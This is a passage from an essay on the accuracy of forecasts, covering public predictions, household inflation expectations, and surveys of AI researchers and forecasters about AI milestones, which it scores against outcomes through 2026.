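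The public did best at predicting that everyday life would not change dramatically, and at foreseeing some social changes. CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) reports that most people expected gay marriage to be legal and commonplace. The Supreme Court made it legal nationwide in 2015. At most about a third of Americans supported it in the late 1990s, so many people must have predicted something they opposed. They may have noticed that attitudes were already changing, as the planners of 1964 had noticed the satellites already in orbit.

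The misses on medicine look more like the result of hope. Everybody wants cancer cured, so the optimists had no opponents to balance them. Japan's experts made the same mistake about the spread of cancer, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the public was too gloomy about crime. In 1998, 57% expected the crime rate to be worse by 2025, but the rate of violent crime in 2024 was about a third lower than in 1998. Large majorities also expected medical care to be harder to afford (62%) and the threat of terrorism to be greater (70%). The forecast about medical care looks right, since health care rose from about 13% of the American economy to about 18%. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came three years after the poll, but whether the threat of terrorism was greater in 2025 than in 1998 is a matter of judgement.

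Other items are hard to grade because, like the early Delphi forecasts, they are vague. Two thirds expected an environmental catastrophe and 51% thought the country might be in a full-scale war by 2025. A grader could reasonably call either forecast right or wrong. The same is true of the forecast, made by 52%, that working from home would be widespread, since somewhat more than a fifth of American workers did at least part of their work at home in 2025.

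Checks like this are rare. An early one, Toch's *Perception of Future Events* (1958), compared predictions from 1942 with the state of the world in 1952. The closest thing to a continuous series covers a much less representative group, the users of Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, who have posted predictions in threads since 2008. HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* (2026) had graded 5,807 of them by late November 2026, and 41% had come true cleanly. The rate was 40% for predictions about 2009 and 41% for those about 2014. This steady rate does not show much about skill, because the users choose what to predict, and someone who forecasts only surprises and is right 40% of the time may be an excellent forecaster.

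### Households and inflation

The best regular test of the public's forecasts concerns prices. The University of Michigan asks several hundred American households every month whether prices in general will go up, go down or stay the same over the next 12 months, and by what percentage.

For most of the 2010s the median household expected inflation of about 3%, while consumer prices were rising by less than 2% a year. Professionals expected about 2%, which was much closer. Inflation then rose sharply. In May 2021 the median household expected 4.6%, and prices rose by 8.6% over the following 12 months. In April 2022 households expected 5.4%, and prices rose by 4.9%. As a result, households did slightly better than professionals in the Chicago Fed's comparison for 2020–23.

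Some of that success came from habit, since people who always expect inflation above 2% look accurate when it rises. Households did raise their forecasts during 2021, but they still underestimated inflation in the first year of the surge by about four percentage points.

Over a longer period the gap between the two groups is small. In 2007 Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei compared many ways of forecasting American inflation and found the households' median only slightly worse than the professionals'. The households' upward bias probably mattered less in the decades when inflation swung widely than in the calm 2010s, when there were few other sources of error.

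Households pay most attention to the prices they see often. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko reported in 2015 that the level of oil prices accounted for more than half of the historical difference between households' and professionals' inflation forecasts. When petrol prices rise, people expect prices in general to rise. After Trump won in November 2024, Republicans in the Michigan survey lowered their inflation forecasts and Democrats raised theirs. These partisan shifts largely offset each other if the sample has a steady balance of the two parties. Petrol prices move both groups' forecasts in the same direction, so their effect does not cancel out.

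## Surveys of AI researchers and what has become of their forecasts

AI researchers know their subject far better than households know inflation, but unlike professional economic forecasters, they seldom make forecasts, and hardly anyone scores the ones they do make. Since 2012 they have answered a series of surveys about when machines will be able to do what people do. The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, such as writing a good school essay or beating the best players of a video game, and some of the forecast dates for these have now passed. Respondents answer once, without feedback, and each combined forecast is a simple average of their answers.

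The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013 and published it in 2016 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues extended the question to every task in the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which they repeated in 2022 and 2023. A separate team ran a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*.

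| Asked in | Responses | Response rate | What machines can do | Year of even odds | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
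| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys that produced the 2040 and 2061 forecasts asked about different events and sampled different people, so the later date does not mean that researchers became more pessimistic. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialty whose members try to build human-level machines. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the conference group was predisposed to early dates. That group's median was 2040, against 2050 for the most-cited authors.

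The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys are comparable because they used the same wording. The forecast date moved one year earlier in the six years between the first two surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues and those from the new ones gave dates only about three months apart.

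*Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but the change that followed was in the opposite direction, towards an earlier date.

### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Nobody can score the "every task" forecast yet, but the 2016 survey also listed 32 narrower milestones. Respondents gave the years by which each had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

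In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened by early 2023. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or if the time to every date had been divided by 1.5 (0.29). This suggests that the researchers had the overall pace about right.

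The researchers were less accurate about which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers' ordering did contain some information, since by Levermore's original tallies, randomly shuffling their probabilities among the milestones would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average (the one shuffle Levermore tried scored 0.31). Part of the weakness also comes from the scoring method, which rounded probabilities down. A milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% throughout.

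*Through a Glass Darkly*, a separate check by Alexander from 2023, reports a similar result. Six milestones came later than the median date and six came earlier. Only one fell outside the researchers' 90% range: beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected by 2020.

### The same questions in 2022

The second survey, from 2022, did much worse on the same list. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than its respondents expected and none came later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date.

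Some of these milestones had already been reached when the survey went out. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, the year given by the median forecast in 2016, yet the 2022 respondents put this milestone in 2027. They may not have expected a survey about the future to include past events. They also put five other milestones between four and ten years away that, according to Alexander's judges, were met by ChatGPT, which came out about four months after the survey closed. The correlation between the expected and actual order of the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

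### Mathematics, coding and games by December 2026

The table shows some of the forecast dates alongside what has happened. The 2016 and 2022 figures are the medians that Alexander lists. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and give the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%, so small differences between the 2022 and 2023 columns mean little. "By 2033" marks milestones that the 2023 respondents expected within ten years.

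| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Such theorems in 2026, "routinely" arguable |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
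| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Build a payment website from scratch | Not asked | Not asked | 2028 | Very probably reached |
| Find and patch a flaw in widely used software | Not asked | Not asked | By 2033 | Reached in 2025, with human review |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | Not asked | Not asked | 2042 | Disputed |
| Win at top-level poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
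| Learn a random video game as fast as a novice | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Partial |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |

The largest miss is in mathematics. The 2023 respondents' combined estimate was that it would take 27 years before an AI system, given a list of long-unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, three years and one month after the survey, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it found with Claude, the company's AI system, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

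A strict grader could reject this result because Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work, but that would make little difference to the date. In October 2026 an Anthropic model found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic, with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for about 25 years. On either reading the forecast was about 24 years too late, and slightly more if we count the further year that "feasible" allowed a laboratory to do the work.

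If the chance of success were the same every year, a median of 27 years would imply a chance of about 8% within the first 3.1 years. An 8% event is unusual, but one could put it down to luck if it were the only early arrival.

Researchers revised their forecast dates for mathematics more than almost any others. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier and the date for the Putnam competition moved 24 years earlier. The Putnam date was still too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

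The coding forecasts were also too late, but by years rather than decades. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 human-reviewed security fixes to open-source projects. I know of no formal test of the payment website, but Infobae reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026), and I would be surprised if it could not build one.

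It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the research paper milestone. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that a Claude model chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 human experts. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

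For games, the best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. In March 2026 people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These results fall short of the milestone, which requires a model to handle any video game, including difficult ones, within ten minutes of play.

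### The 2022 tournament

Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting, so superforecasters might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (XPT), discussed earlier, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. For questions too distant to score, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would answer. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Only about two dozen experts answered that question, and nine of them specialised in AI.

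Both groups forecast badly on the AI questions that have resolved, and the superforecasters did worse than the domain experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. According to the institute, the superforecasters also gave probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores AI reached on three written tests by mid-2025, and the experts gave 21% to 44%.

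Across all subjects the two groups had been about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' skill seems to have helped them less on AI, probably because it rests partly on expecting things to change slowly. That expectation works well for most political and economic questions over a few months.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that implies even odds by about 2037. Because the question counts substantial help, the event has happened even if humans contributed to the solution. The 60% forecast was respectable, but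 the implied date was about a decade too late.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach a much broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The milestone is an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts as reached once more than half of the panel agrees. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

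Those dates are easy to misread because they assume that the event happens this century. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the event has an 80% chance of happening this century, its overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between the experts' two points puts at about 2057. This estimate is rough, since it combines medians that may come from different people.

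Such forecasts can date quickly. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The evaluation group METR maintains this measure, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, which was most of the increase the experts had expected over eight months.

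All these answers also came before the proofs and refutations of October and November 2026. The dates of 2050 and 2047 are the panel's view in the spring, and the next answers may not be close to them, given the thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People at the leading AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compared surveys of Anthropic staff and US adults from August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about how fast it would progress.

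The staff have seen models that the public has not. They have also chosen to work at a company founded on the expectation of rapid progress, and they gain if it succeeds. So they are better informed, but their answers also reflect the kind of selection that Walsh suspected in the conference group. The question resolves in 2030, and until then the comparison shows only how far apart the two groups are.

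The institute's panel has a similar gap. Members of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2037, the experts by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028.

### AI topics in Japan's surveys

Japan's national surveys go back much further. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched NISTEP's database of about 10,000 topics for the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 122 topics, none of them from the first three surveys.

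| Survey | Year | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1987 | 13 |
| Fifth | 1992 | 14 |
| Sixth | 1997 | 10 |
| Seventh | 2001 | 5 |
| Eighth | 2005 | 1 |
| Ninth | 2010 | 0 |
| Tenth | 2015 | 6 |
| Eleventh | 2019 | 29 |
| Twelfth | 2025 | 44 |

The number of AI topics follows booms in AI research with a lag of a few years. The 2010 committee members listed none, shortly before the advances in neural networks that led to today's systems, though they may have described some of the same abilities in words that a keyword search would miss. The topics have also changed. Those from the 1980s and 1990s included circuits joined to living cells and a workstation that could stand in for a secretary. The latest list includes an AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment.

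Kishimoto and Tomizawa do not report how many of the topics came true. But their counts illustrate Gordon and Helmer's warning that a Delphi survey misses unexpected advances, since averaging the 2010 responses could not have produced a forecast about AI.

### Why so many dates were too late

One explanation is that respondents judge how hard something is and translate that into a comfortable number of years away, rather than having a date in mind. Alexander calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's remark that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. A forecast made only this way would move one year later for every year that passes, while a forecast of a specific date would change only in response to news. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

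This would also explain the good results of the 2016 survey. If respondents always put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, their forecasts will look accurate when the survey happens to take place about seven years before a breakthrough, and far too late when it takes place a few months before.

Researchers' own experience should have led them to forecast earlier dates. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the gap to human-level performance in their area had closed since they started working in it. At the same pace, the rest would close in a median of 19 years, less than the 24 years they gave for machines to do every task. Only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive, so most were probably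 improvising, which is also when wording matters most. Asking for the probability by a fixed year put even odds 34 years away, while asking for the year at a fixed probability put them 17 years away.

Unclear milestones explain some of the misses. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, objected to Levermore's verdicts on sorting lists and writing Python code because the questions specified a certain kind of neural network learning in a certain way. Readers' comments also led Levermore to change the verdicts on the video game StarCraft and on explaining a program's moves, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander's table for 2016 lists transcribing speech and building a three-dimensional scene from video as things AI had already learned to do, but his table for 2022 lists both as still to come.

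But disputes of this kind change a verdict by a few years, or affect one milestone in 32, which is too little to explain the difference between 2050 and 2026. If anything, leaving out the two contested milestones understates how far the 2022 forecasts erred on the late side, since counting them would add two more that were reached earlier than forecast.

The forecasts also depend on who answers. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, the invitation reached 18,459 working addresses and 15% of recipients replied. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Industry researchers work closest to the strongest systems, so their underrepresentation might have made the forecasts later.

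The data give little support, however, for a large effect from who replied. Citations and years in the field made no significant difference to the date by which respondents expected machines to do every task. The clearest divide was between respondents who took their first degree in Asia and the rest, who gave a date 11 years later. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, but correcting for that would move the combined date by a year or two at most. The mix of respondents did matter in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which included 72 conference-goers.

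Slow updating therefore looks like the main cause, though shared error may have contributed. If the whole field underestimated how many separate tasks a single large language model would learn, nobody's private knowledge would have helped much in 2022, and inviting four times as many people the following year could not have removed the error.

### Forecasts that were too early

Some of the forecasts were too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020, to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2021 and to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. By Alexander's count, none of these had happened by 2023. According to Levermore, progress was faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. The 2022 respondents again named Angry Birds as the milestone they expected soonest.

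A likely reason is that language models learn from text, which is abundant on the internet, while there is no comparable record of how to fold a shirt. Researchers in 2016 could not have known how much this would matter. They judged difficulty partly by how hard tasks seem to people, and by that standard proving a famous theorem is much further off than playing a children's game.

The oldest forecasts were too early by a much wider margin. The 1964 automation panel predicted that a machine would score above 150 on a standard IQ test by 1990, about three decades too early.

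### From short-range items to long-range dates

Recent milestones arrived earlier than forecast, so the forecast date for AI doing every task may also be too late. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the number of milestones. Five of the nine milestones in the 2022 survey that arrived early came with one product, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. If the errors on 32 milestones had a correlation of 0.5, the milestones would be equivalent to about two independent tests under the formula for shared error.

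The long-range question also differs from the milestone questions. A typical milestone is reached when one system does one thing, while the date when AI can do every task depends on the last task it learns to do. That task may well be physical, and forecasts for physical tasks have tended to be too early. Levermore looked for evidence that people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones and found none either way.

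Respondents in 2023 forecast that machines would do every task better than people in 2047 and would solve a famous open problem three years later. That order is consistent, because such problems had defeated every human who tried them. It suggests that respondents expected AI to solve one only after it had reached general ability. Instead, AI solved the famous problem while the same generation of models still could not meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work. The respondents were wrong about the order as well as the date, so a correction to one date cannot simply be applied to the others.

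The open problem took 3.1 years instead of the forecast 27, or about 11% of the forecast time. Applying the same ratio to the 24-year forecast for every task would give less than three years, which would have put that event in the middle of 2026, but it did not happen then.
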